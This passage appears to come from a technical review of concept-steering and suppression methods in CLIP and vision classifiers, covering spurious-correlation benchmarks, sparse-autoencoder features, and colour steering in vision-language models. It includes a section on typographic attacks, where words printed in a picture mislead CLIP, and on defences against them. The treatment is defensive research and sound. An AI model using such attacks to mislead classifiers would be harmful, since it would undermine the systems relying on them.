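That is plausible, but the accuracies could also be explained more simply by a lower threshold for "blond". Blond people make up about 13% of the test pictures. Accuracy on them rose by 5.1 points while overall accuracy fell by 0.4, so accuracy on everyone else must have fallen by about 1.2 points. A lower threshold would have a similar effect, and it could help blond men most if many of them score just below the old threshold. One of the concepts flagged for "not blond" showed only dark hair, and suppressing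 it would favour the answer "blond" whatever the person's gender. Lowering the threshold until accuracy on blond people reached 86.4%, and then comparing worst-group accuracy, would distinguish the two explanations.

A shifted threshold can't explain the Waterbirds result, because accuracy rose for both classes, by 8.5 points on waterbirds and, by the same arithmetic, by about 3 on landbirds.

### Coloured digits and a shifted audit set

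Vitry and colleagues varied the audit set only for Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. In training, each digit had its own colour in 95% of the pictures. They used one audit set with this pairing, and two others, one with no pairing and one with a different pairing, to test whether concepts found in data without the training correlation still help. The classifier was a small three-layer network, and its worst-group accuracy without suppression was 31.2%.

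| Audit set | Concepts flagged, on average | Worst group, flagged concepts suppressed | Worst group, random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairing | 4.9 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |
| No pairing | 5.7 | 15.0 ± 12.8 | 4.6 ± 7.0 |
| Different pairing | 2.7 | 30.4 ± 7.1 | 19.1 ± 10.4 |

Suppression didn't raise worst-group accuracy with any of the audit sets, and it halved it with the unpaired one. Overall accuracy started at 76.7%, stayed within half a point of that with the first and third audit sets, and fell to 74.1% with the second.

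Suppressing the flagged concepts did not repair the classifier, even though they did capture the colours. Their correlation with colour averaged about 0.40 to 0.48, well above that of the other concepts, and when an image classifier labelled their crops, the right colour was usually among its top five labels. Suppressing them also did 10 to 12 points less harm than suppressing random concepts.

Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour is entangled with digit shape when the factorisation has only eight concepts per class, so subtracting the colour also removes evidence about the digit. The layer used may also contribute. Fel and colleagues describe how networks progressively merge the representations of images from the same class in layers closer to the output, which blends distinct concepts. They recommend splitting a blended concept again at an earlier layer. Vitry and colleagues leave that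 to future work, so the explanation is untested.

In both columns of results, accuracy is lowest where suppression removed the most concepts and highest where it removed the fewest. The shifted audit set may have done best mainly because it flagged only 2.7 concepts. The number of concepts removed might also explain the poor result with the unpaired set, which surprised Vitry and colleagues because the scores had tracked colour well there.

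Vitry and colleagues also applied the method to a digit classifier trained without any link between colour and digit. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 concepts with a biased audit set and 2.1 with an unbiased one. Suppressing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with the biased set and 75.5% with the unbiased one, while random suppression lowered it to 79.3% and 81.5% respectively. The researchers expected a drop because there was no bias to remove. But someone who doesn't know which bias a classifier has may not know whether it has one, and could make a sound model worse by using this method.

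A stricter threshold would have prevented that, since no concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7. In the biased digit models, scores were a reliable sign of colour only from about 0.7 upward. The threshold of 0.55 came from Waterbirds and appears too low for digits. But Vitry and colleagues point out that raising it would make the method miss more real biases.

Some biases produced no flagged concept. The nines, for example, were mostly grey, but none of the ten runs flagged a concept for them with any audit set. Vitry and colleagues think the network treats grey as the default and hardly encodes it. A factorisation that can only add parts has no obvious way to represent the absence of other colours as a clue.

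### What the audit set must contain

The method needs correct class labels to identify mistakes, and it needs enough mistakes to work with. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a class that the network recognises 90% of the time has five false negatives, and one of them can move a concept's score by 0.1. If the audit set shares the training correlation, the most useful mistakes, such as misclassified waterbirds on land, are rare. It is unclear how much the Waterbirds result depended on them, because Vitry and colleagues describe that audit set as biased but take it from the validation split, which has balanced backgrounds in the standard version of Waterbirds.

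The audit pictures must also contain the misleading attribute, such as water, because the concepts come from crops of those pictures. The attribute does not have to be correlated with the label.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) looks for biases in a classifier's weights, so it doesn't need examples of the classifier's mistakes. Its method, BEE, uses a model such as CLIP that represents images and text in the same space. BEE trains a linear classifier on the image representations, starting each class's weights at the representation of the class name. Training moves the weights towards whatever accompanies the class in the data. BEE then compares the trained weights with phrases from automatic captions, excluding those that describe the classes themselves. A phrase scores high for a class if it is much closer to that class's weights than to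 the weights of the class it fits least.

One such phrase for ImageNet's "fire truck" class was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl, all of which the classifier recognised. When they generated peafowl together with firemen, it recognised 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks, although no picture contained a fire truck. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, which has no connection to CLIP, fell from 100% to 30.1% on the same pictures, so the association probably comes from ImageNet.

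BEE can therefore find a bias when the data contain no exceptions to it. In one test, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the rare groups from the training data and penalised the linear classifier for relying on the concepts that BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when random concepts were penalised instead. On CelebA it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

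BEE can find only what the captions mention, and it may miss fine visual details that the shared space doesn't preserve. It also examines a newly trained linear classifier, whereas Vitry and colleagues examine the deployed network and obtain directions that they can subtract from its representations. *Classifier-to-Bias* needs no labelled pictures. A language model generates a list of possible biases from a description of the task, and a search tool collects pictures to test them on.

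## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP

With only eight concepts per class, Vitry and colleagues' factorisation seems to have left colour mixed with digit shape. A much larger set of concepts might separate them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) learned dictionaries of 49,152 features for the layers of CLIP and switched off the features that responded to a misleading attribute. They tried this with blond hair in CelebA, backgrounds in Waterbirds, and misleading words written on pictures. The experiment with written words comes closest to a real transfer test, because the features came from synthetic pictures and the test pictures came from other collections.

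### Classifying with sentences instead of a trained head

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, you write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The prediction is the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training pictures of the classes.

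The length of the picture's vector scales all the similarities equally, so it can't change which class wins. Let tₖ be the text vector for class k, scaled to length 1, and let P be the matrix that maps the picture's final representation h into the space shared with text. CLIP then predicts the class with the largest

tₖᵀPh

The text vectors do the work of the trained weights in an ordinary head, and new class names give a new head.

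CLIP therefore never learned the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set, and any bias it has comes from the captioned pictures it was trained on. That bias is severe enough that CLIP got only 22.43% right in its worst Waterbirds group, where random guessing would get 50%. One plausible reason is that a picture of a lake matches the word "waterbird" better than a picture of a forest does, whichever bird is in it.

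### What a sparse autoencoder does to a representation

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum:

h = Σ fⱼ(h)nⱼ + b + ε(h)

Each nⱼ is a feature direction of length 1, fⱼ(h) is the amount of that feature in h, b is a constant, and ε(h) is the part of h that the sum doesn't capture. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the amounts at zero. To do this, Joseph and colleagues trained "vanilla" SAEs with a penalty on large amounts, and Top-K SAEs that keep only the k largest amounts, for example 64. Each representation has 768 numbers, so the 49,152 directions can't all be perpendicular. But because only a small share of them is active at once (typically 300 to 700 for an image patch in the vanilla SAEs), the network can find a separate direction for blond hair or for printed text without labelled pictures.

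Switching off feature j means setting fⱼ to zero, which changes the representation to

h − fⱼ(h)nⱼ

This differs from projection in how much it subtracts. In the earlier ruler example, projection set components of 3 (without a ruler) and 5 (with one) both to 0. Suppose a feature's amount is the component minus 3, with a minimum of zero. The amounts are then 0 and 2, so switching the feature off leaves the first picture alone and brings the second down to 3. A good feature thus has its own detector built in. (*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) amplifies SAE features instead.)

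The part of the representation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, ε, limits what switching off features can achieve. The Top-K SAEs with k = 64 explained 68% to 83% of the variance in the representations they were trained on. Joseph and colleagues evidently kept ε in place, since switching off random features often left accuracy exactly unchanged. Any part of the water background in ε therefore remains after features are switched off.

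### The steerability score

Before removing anything, Joseph and colleagues measured how strongly each feature can move CLIP's output. They had CLIP spread its probability over a vocabulary of 5,000 words, then set one feature to a fixed strength at every position in the picture and compared the probabilities. The *steerability* of a feature is

S = average over pictures of Σ (new probability − old probability)²

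where the sum runs over the words. If a feature moves all the probability onto n words in equal shares, and these words had almost none before, the n gains contribute n × (1/n)² = 1/n. A threshold of 0.10 thus corresponds to about ten words.

Nothing more changed beyond a strength of 150. At that strength, 1,322 of the 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, the last layer, scored above 0.10 (11%). About 100 of them pushed nearly all the probability onto a single concept. Joseph and colleagues plot one that did this for "dragon".

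These results establish that some features can take over the output when someone turns them up very far. They don't establish that a feature gives correct control on new pictures, or even that it is the right feature for the word:

- The score ignores which words gain. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one promoting two related words.
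- It counts lost probability as well as gained. If a picture starts with 0.5 on "dog" and steering scatters this over thousands of words, the loss alone adds 0.25.
- A strength of 150 may produce representations unlike any that CLIP computes from a real picture, which Joseph and colleagues suggest as one reason why some features had diffuse effects.
- Suppression goes the other way, to zero, and a large effect at 150 needn't mean a large effect at zero.

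SAE features reached more words than single neurons did because there are 64 times as many of them. In a 25% sample from layer 11, about 12,000 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while 192 of the 768 neurons reached about 50. The neurons therefore reached more words per direction. Joseph and colleagues say that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable.

### Choosing the features to switch off

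The suppression tests don't use the steerability score. Joseph and colleagues split the training pictures by whether they show the attribute and select feature j if

(average fⱼ with the attribute) > (average fⱼ without it) + τ

They tried values of τ between 0.000001 and 1 for each layer and chose among them using validation data. Their strict rule selects for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Their relaxed rule prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

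The method compares all pictures with the attribute to all pictures without it, so it has the same weakness as the biased mean difference. In CelebA, the task here is to recognise gender, with blond hair as the misleading attribute, which reverses the usual task. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) notes that women make up over 94% of the blond training pictures. They make up only 52% of the others, by the group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024). A feature that responds to women with strength 1 and to men with strength 0 would therefore differ by about 0.43 between the two sets, enough to pass a low threshold, even though the classifier depends on it. In Waterbirds, the same calculation gives 0.84 for a feature that responds to waterbirds. Tuning the threshold τ on validation data offers some protection, because removing such features would tend to lower accuracy there, but it can't help if a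 useful bird feature differs by more than the background features do.

### Results on faces and birds

The table gives the best layer under each rule. The percentages come from Joseph and colleagues, and the picture counts are calculated from them.

| Task and rule | Best layer | Worst group, before and after | Correct pictures | Worst group, random features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 7 and 8 | 77.78, 81.11 | 140, 146 of 180 | 77.78 in every run |
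| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 77.78, 86.67 | 140, 156 of 180 | 77.22 to 78.89 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 22.43, 24.61 | 144, 158 of 642 | 22.27 to 22.43 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 22.43, 36.6 | 144, 235 of 642 | 22.12 to 22.59 |

The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of the 180 blond men and 642 waterbirds on land in the test sets. The overall accuracies on CelebA are all multiples of 1/720, so Joseph and colleagues probably used 180 pictures from each of the four groups instead of the full test set of 19,962.

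Under the strict rule, then, the gain on CelebA is six pictures. Whether this gain could be due to chance depends on how many pictures changed in each direction, which Joseph and colleagues don't report. If six pictures of blond men went from wrong to correct and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time. If seven became correct and one became wrong, it would do so about 7% of the time. For Waterbirds, a net gain of 14 pictures is within the usual margin for chance if about 50 or more changed.

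These calculations also assume a single test, but Joseph and colleagues tried several SAEs at each of twelve layers. Although they chose τ on validation data, the table in their main text shows the best SAE for each layer, apparently judged on the test set. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, the table combines results from two SAEs. The overall accuracy of 71.95% comes from a Top-K SAE whose worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%, while the worst-group accuracy of 24.61% comes from a vanilla SAE whose overall accuracy was 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%.

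The full results in the appendix are more informative than the best ones. On CelebA, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy for 40 of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE, including all twenty in layers 5 to 8, and lowered it for none. The combinations share the same 180 blond men, so they aren't 58 independent confirmations, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such consistent results, so the effect is probably real, though small.

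On Waterbirds, five of 36 combinations raised worst-group accuracy, two lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The larger drop, for a Top-K SAE at layer 0, was from 144 correct pictures to 130. This drop is as large as the headline gain, and its threshold had passed the same check on validation data, so the strict result on Waterbirds is weak evidence.

The relaxed results are much stronger. A gain of 91 pictures out of 642 is far too large to be explained by chance or by picking the best of 36, and the vanilla SAEs at layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 also gained between 34 and 74 pictures. The other groups were allowed to lose accuracy, but they lost little on the test set. If the same group was worst before and after steering, the others lost a net 18 pictures on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. CLIP still misclassified 407 of the 642 birds after steering.

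It is also unclear how the gain on Waterbirds came about. Joseph and colleagues define the attribute as a water background, but switching off water features can't help much in classifying a waterbird standing in a forest. Their example features include both land and water backgrounds, so presumably they switched off land features here.

When the rule changed, the best layer moved from 2 to 5 on Waterbirds, and from 7 and 8 to 9 on CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that early layers best separate diffuse attributes, such as backgrounds, and later layers best separate localised ones, such as blond hair. The results under both rules fit this pattern, but two attributes are too few to establish it.

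SAEs trained on ImageNet did at least as well as SAEs trained on CelebA or Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the specialised SAEs changed nothing under the strict rule and reached 30.22% under the relaxed one. A general SAE seems to work on new kinds of picture, although picking features from it still required labelled pictures from the new dataset.

### Why the random control is weak

Switching off random features had almost no effect on the worst group, so the choice of features clearly matters. But most of the 49,152 features are inactive on any given picture, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. The control therefore probably disturbed the representation far less than the targeted suppression did, and it can't show what an equally large disturbance would have done. Random features that are as active as the selected ones would make a better comparison. At layer 2 on Waterbirds,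 however, the random set evidently did include active features, because switching it off lowered overall accuracy from 68.81% to 64.2%.

Joseph and colleagues also applied their selection rule to single neurons. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy to at most 80.56% under the relaxed rule, compared with 86.67% for SAE features. On Waterbirds, accuracy did not change at any layer, perhaps because no threshold helped on the validation data, so the search selected no neurons to remove.

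### Misleading words on pictures

A *typographic attack* is a word placed in a picture to make a classifier label the picture by the word instead of the object. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) shows a dog that CLIP classifies as a mouse because of a yellow tag with the word "mouse" on it. CLIP is prone to this because it learned from captioned pictures, and the text in a picture often matches its caption.

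To find the features for text, Joseph and colleagues copied ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and added a misleading word to every picture in the copy. They compared the two versions with the same selection rule as before, but only at the last layer. The pairs are generated, like those that gave Bareeva and colleagues their best-aligned directions, so this comparison is far cleaner than the ones for CelebA and Waterbirds.

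They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This threshold is well above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The resulting set had 495 features, 1% of the dictionary. Switching them off lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

The tests used three other sets of images. RTA-100, which Azuma and Matsui collected for their own defence, has 1,000. PAINT, named after an earlier defence, has 110. Disentangling, by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, has 171 by Azuma and Matsui's count. The attacks in these sets are mostly words on notes or tags attached to everyday objects, so the lettering, objects and image style all differ from those in the synthetic set. Joseph and colleagues had fixed the layer, thresholds and features before these tests. The tests therefore meet the conditions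 for a transfer test, while those on CelebA and Waterbirds do not.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Switching off the features corrected a net total of about 60 pictures in RTA-100 and 43 in Disentangling, both well beyond chance. In PAINT it corrected about five, which could be chance even if it made no correct classification wrong. The suppression found on synthetic text thus worked on real notes in at least two of the three sets. This is the paper's best evidence that steering can still work when the dataset changes. That evidence would be stronger with a random control, which Joseph and colleagues report only for the other two tasks.

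Their claim to state-of-the-art performance is harder to defend. Azuma and Matsui's method, *Defense-Prefix*, learns one vector and inserts it before the class name in the text prompt, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". By itself, it did better than the SAE method on RTA-100 and Disentangling. The SAE method led only on PAINT, by 0.67 to 0.66, a difference of one picture. The two methods are easy to combine because one changes the text side and the other the image side. The combination had the best or joint best score on all three sets, but it beat both separate methods only on Disentangling.

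The scores also depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons are only reliable within one table. For a CLIP model of the same size, Azuma and Matsui report accuracies without a defence of 47.2% on RTA-100, 50.0% on PAINT and 43.3% on Disentangling, which are 10 to 19 points below those of Joseph and colleagues. The two groups may have used different pre-trained weights or candidate labels.

### Switching off attention heads instead

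Two later defences suppress whole *attention heads*, the units in a transformer layer that move information from one position in the picture to another. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which shares two co-authors with the SAE paper, targets heads that pass text from the image patches to the class token. To find them, the team printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by one point. In the smallest model, they switched off eight of 144 heads.

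Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 percentage points in all five CLIP models on all three sets of attacks. Five models give broader evidence than one, but the method removes an attention head's entire output to the class token rather than a single direction or feature.

Hufe and colleagues also measured whether CLIP can still read, which Joseph and colleagues did not. On a test of recognising printed words from a short list of candidates, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 55.5% to 25.0%, and the other models lost between 12 and 30 points. This is expected if the heads carry text, but it means that "less than 1% accuracy lost" is true only for tasks in which text is irrelevant. The defence would be a poor choice for a classifier that identifies medicines by their packaging. Switching off the 495 SAE features might also impair reading, and the drop of 0.7 points on ImageNet wouldn't reveal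 it.

They also compared their method with finding the text in each picture and blurring it. On synthetic attacks, blurring did better in all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas switching off heads adds no computation once someone has chosen them. But for a user who only wants protection and can run the extra step, blurring is a strong alternative to any form of steering.

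Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, again use sparse dictionaries, this time to choose which attention heads to modify. They train a dictionary for each head and look at the pictures that activate each feature most. The pictures for a text feature may have nothing in common except the text, while those for a "mallard" feature resemble each other. The method can therefore find heads that are likely to handle text without using labels, by selecting those whose features mostly have dissimilar pictures. In those heads, it redirects the class token's attention away from the image patches.

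These are average accuracies over the same five sizes of CLIP model:

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 |
| Heads chosen without labels | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| The same, only when active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 76.8 |

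The method in the last row switches off a head only if its output for the picture is unusually large compared with its output for pictures without text. This is the same idea as the detector condition in reactive correction, and here it works as hoped. It keeps most of the protection and removes nearly all of the drop in performance on clean pictures, which shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.4 in the largest model.

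Liu, Ye and colleagues also ran a more demanding random control. For each model, they switched off twenty random sets of heads, each the same size as the chosen set and from the same late layers. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, the average effect ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points on average. Random heads disturb the representation, unlike random SAE features. Some random sets helped by 12 to 16 points. In the largest model, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen heads, so a comparison with only that set could have made the selection method seem useless. Over twenty draws, the chosen heads were clearly better on average and reduced clean accuracy far less.

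The confidence intervals support the doubt about PAINT. Of the 20 gains from the label-free heads across models and attack sets, 19 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was a gain of 6.4 points on PAINT, with an interval from −2.7 to +15.5.

Nobody has yet compared SAE suppression directly with these defences. Liu, Ye and colleagues left it out because of limited access to code, but they infer from its similarity to Defense-Prefix that SAE steering can't perform much better than Defense-Prefix does. That inference is too strong, because Joseph and colleagues tested only one layer of one model against these attacks.

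All of these results are for attackers who don't know about the defence. Hufe and colleagues think it is infeasible to optimise an attack against their defence, because an attacker can't compute gradients for the placement of text. An attacker could still try many variants and keep the ones that work. Liu, Ye and colleagues say that heavily warped or very faint text might still work after they switch off their chosen heads, but neither group has tested such text.

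## Amplifying concepts, and moving directions from synthetic to real images

Two experiments extend Joseph and colleagues' work on CLIP. The first strengthens features, chosen without labels, instead of removing them. The second takes colour directions from drawings of simple shapes and uses them to change a model's colour predictions for photographs.

### Strengthening what a picture already contains

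Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Sparse Steering*, later retitled *Beyond Interpretability*, build a separate steering vector for every picture. They train a Top-K SAE on the representations of CLIP's class token, using a dataset's training pictures without their labels. For a test picture, the method multiplies the amounts of the active features by a factor γ, converts both the original and the enlarged amounts back into a representation, and takes the difference:

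v = (γ − 1) Σ fⱼ(h)nⱼ

As before, fⱼ(h) is the amount of feature j in the representation h, and nⱼ is the feature's direction. The method adds λv to h, then shrinks the new representation to the length of h. Because v is a difference, adding λv doesn't change whatever part of h the SAE failed to capture.

The strength has two settings, γ and λ, but only the product λ(γ − 1) matters in the formula. Chatzoudis and colleagues say the best settings have λγ between 2 and 3, but that can't be the whole rule, because γ = 1 and λ = 3 would satisfy it and change nothing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, where λ(γ − 1) is 1.05, so every active feature is roughly doubled. All the combinations they tried beat unsteered CLIP, though accuracy fell at high strengths. Finding the best strength by accuracy requires labels, even though steering an image doesn't.

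### Why doubling everything could help

It isn't obvious that this should work. In the two-number classifier with score a + 1.5s, the waterbird on land, (1, −1), scores −0.5 and is misclassified. Doubling both numbers changes the score to −1, and shrinking the doubled vector to its original length returns the score to −0.5.

The outcome changes only if the SAE captures some parts of the picture better than others. If it captures the bird but not the forest, the representation becomes (2, −1) and the score rises to 0.5, which is correct. If it captures the forest but not the bird, the representation becomes (1, −2) and the score falls to −2. The SAE learns to reconstruct representations, so it keeps whatever is prominent. A misleading background can be as prominent as the bird.

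There is a second way in which the method could raise accuracy, and it has little to do with individual features. An SAE's sum includes a constant b, usually close to the average representation of its training pictures. If the SAE rebuilds h well, the active features add up to about h − b. Writing s for λ(γ − 1), the new representation is then

h + s(h − b) = (1 + s)h − sb

which points the same way as h − [s/(1 + s)]b. At s = 1.05 the fraction is 0.51, so the method in effect subtracts half of an average picture from each picture. If this happens at the last layer, and if we ignore a normalisation step there, it lowers the score of each class by a fixed amount. The classes that lose most are those that an average picture already resembles. That is a shift in the thresholds between classes, like the one that amplification caused at a two-class linear head.

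The changes for single classes fit this fairly well. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class. With steering, the version of CLIP that uses fewer patches recognised 14 more trout, which it had mostly mistaken for aquarium fish, but 21 fewer aquarium fish. It recognised 13 more cockroaches, which it had mostly mistaken for beetles, but 15 fewer beetles. It also recognised 25 more tractors and only four fewer lawn mowers, the class it had confused them with, so some thresholds were evidently poorly placed before steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues say that steering separates similar classes, but for trout and cockroaches it looks more like a trade of one error for another.

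They also compared thirteen SAEs of different sizes, and these results are harder to explain. The accuracies all lay between 64.10% and 64.61%, yet the steering vectors from some of the SAEs were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine as low as 0.14. If such different vectors help equally, the gain probably doesn't depend on finding particular features. But if steering works by subtracting an average, the vectors should have been similar, unless the SAEs learned quite different constants. A simple test would be to subtract half of the true average without using an SAE.

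### Gains by dataset

The tests used CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution). The two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, divide a picture into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fourth column shows the results of replacing h with the SAE's amplified reconstruction instead of adding v to h. The last column gives the share of the variance in the representations that the SAE fails to reproduce.

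| Dataset and model | Unsteered | Steered | Amplified reconstruction | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 64.52 | 62.69 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 68.08 | 66.81 | 12 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 52.69 | 49.41 | 25 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 56.14 | 53.28 | 17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 58.14 | 39.49 | 51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 62.92 | 58.81 | 30 |

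Steering raised accuracy in all six cases, by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1 to 2 elsewhere. Keeping the original h was essential, because using the reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by 17 points on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, even after amplification. The gains on the bird dataset, CUB-200, are small compared with a discrepancy in the first version of the paper, which lists the unsteered accuracy of ViT-B/32 on that dataset as 51.76% in one table and 38.68% in another.

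A variant uses class labels in training the SAE, adding a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class average. It raised CIFAR-100 accuracy with ViT-B/32 to 70.64%, but its accuracy was within half a point of the label-free method's in the other five cases, including Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, where it was slightly lower.

The largest gains came from a version called VS2++, which looks up the 50 training pictures most similar to the test picture and labels them with CLIP's own predictions. It then subtracts the average steering vector of one group of neighbours from that of another. This raised accuracy by 15 to 16 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and by 1 to 2 on CUB-200. On the first two datasets, subtracting the groups' average CLIP representations gained about as much, so most of the improvement came from using the neighbours rather than from the SAE. The SAE did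 help on CUB-200, which contains pictures of birds, where subtracting the CLIP averages lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

This version can also reinforce a mistake, depending on how it forms the groups. In the paper's equations, the favoured group is the neighbours that share the test picture's predicted label, so if CLIP takes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the method pushes the picture further towards "landbird". In the description of the experiments, the favoured group instead has the label that is most common among the neighbours, which could override a wrong first guess.

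Chatzoudis and colleagues also report accuracies of 90% to 97.5% with steering vectors built from ten typical pictures of the correct class. This procedure needs the true label of each test picture, so it effectively supplies the answer. The result does show that some directions are strong enough to determine the prediction, but many of them overlap. The beetle and cockroach directions, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so steering towards one is nearly the same as steering towards the other.

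### SAEs on unfamiliar datasets

In all of these tests, the SAE's training data included pictures from the same dataset, which is the mildest of the four levels of transfer. The later version of the paper also applies one shared SAE to datasets it was not trained on, and accuracy fell on aircraft, the SUN collection of scenes and CUB-200. One would expect this drop if the features miss what distinguishes the new pictures, or if the constant b is the average of the wrong pictures.

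Chatzoudis and colleagues add a fallback that depends on the variance the SAE misses. Missed variance seems a sensible warning sign for unfamiliar images, since measuring it needs no labels, but it is a poor guide to how much steering will help on familiar ones. With ViT-B/32, the SAE missed least on CUB-200, where steering helped least, and twice as much on Tiny-ImageNet, where steering helped more. In the variant with class labels, increasing the penalty raised both the missed variance, from 34% to 57%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 68.8% to 70.8%.

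The paper says that the method makes CLIP more robust to spurious correlations, but it includes no test set that breaks such a correlation. Waterbirds would be an obvious choice, because the method could amplify the background there just as easily as the bird.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

The colour experiment changes the dataset much more. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (February 2026) uses drawings of single shapes on a white background, in six colours with one exact RGB value each. The direction for red, for example, is the average representation of the red shapes minus the average over all shapes. This *centroid* direction is another form of the mean difference.

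To turn red into blue, they swapped one direction for the other in every image token:

h → h − (vᵀh)v + (vᵀh)u

Here v is the red direction and u is the blue one, both of length 1. If they are perpendicular, a token with a component of 3 along red and 0 along blue ends up with 0 along red and 3 along blue. As with projection, each token's content determines the strength of the edit, so there was no α to tune on the photographs.

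The models were Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each has an image encoder, a language model, and a layer that translates the encoder's output into the language model's input format. The intervention acts on the translated image tokens. The researchers collected 60 photographs, ten per colour, and asked each model for the colour of the main object in one word. For each model, they kept the photographs it answered correctly and steered each one towards the five other colours. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model named the new colour.

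| Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Probe, restricted by PCA | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Centroid | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The percentages are consistent with 59, 55 and 60 usable photographs at five attempts each, or 295, 275 and 300 attempts. Attempts on the same photograph aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 300. The gap between centroids and plain probes is clear even at that size, but the restricted probe's 3.6-point lead over the centroid in InternVL is uncertain.

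This is strong evidence that a direction found in synthetic pictures can still work on real ones, since the photographs varied in lighting and shade, unlike the drawings. The measure is also strict, because success requires one particular wrong colour, which a disturbance that merely confused the model would rarely produce.

### Why the probes failed

The probes detected colours in new synthetic scenes with 99.6% to 100% accuracy. The paper's explanation is that they learned shortcuts, directions that separate the training examples without matching how the model represents colour. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' findings about probes in classifiers. The results of the *PCA* version also fit this explanation. Principal component analysis finds the few dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keeping only the part of each probe direction within those dimensions improved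 steering in all three models.

The comparison isn't quite fair to probes, however. The centroids came from pictures of a single shape, while the probes were trained on crowded scenes, so the two methods differed in their examples as well as their formulas. The probes were also unusual in using one vector both to select image tokens and to detect whether those tokens contain the colour.

A further experiment, which tried to turn one coloured shape into another in synthetic scenes, such as a red square into a blue triangle, suggests that this design mattered. In Qwen, the original probes detected such objects 99.9% of the time but never steered successfully. Simpler probes, which average all the tokens first, detected them only 88.3% of the time but steered successfully in 53.5% of attempts. The simpler probes succeeded in only 2.9% of attempts in InternVL and 10.4% in Gemma, so they aren't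 a dependable remedy. Centroids succeeded in 78.1% of attempts in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL.

These rates are lower than those for colour partly because the test was harder. The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and still report a third object that nobody had steered. The test on photographs did not include this last check for side effects.

### Why shapes transfer less well

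For shapes, the researchers tried the same step from drawings to photographs. They used photographs paired with people's answers to questions about an object's shape, and again kept those that the model got right.

| Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Probe, restricted by PCA | 9.3 | 22 | 0.9 |
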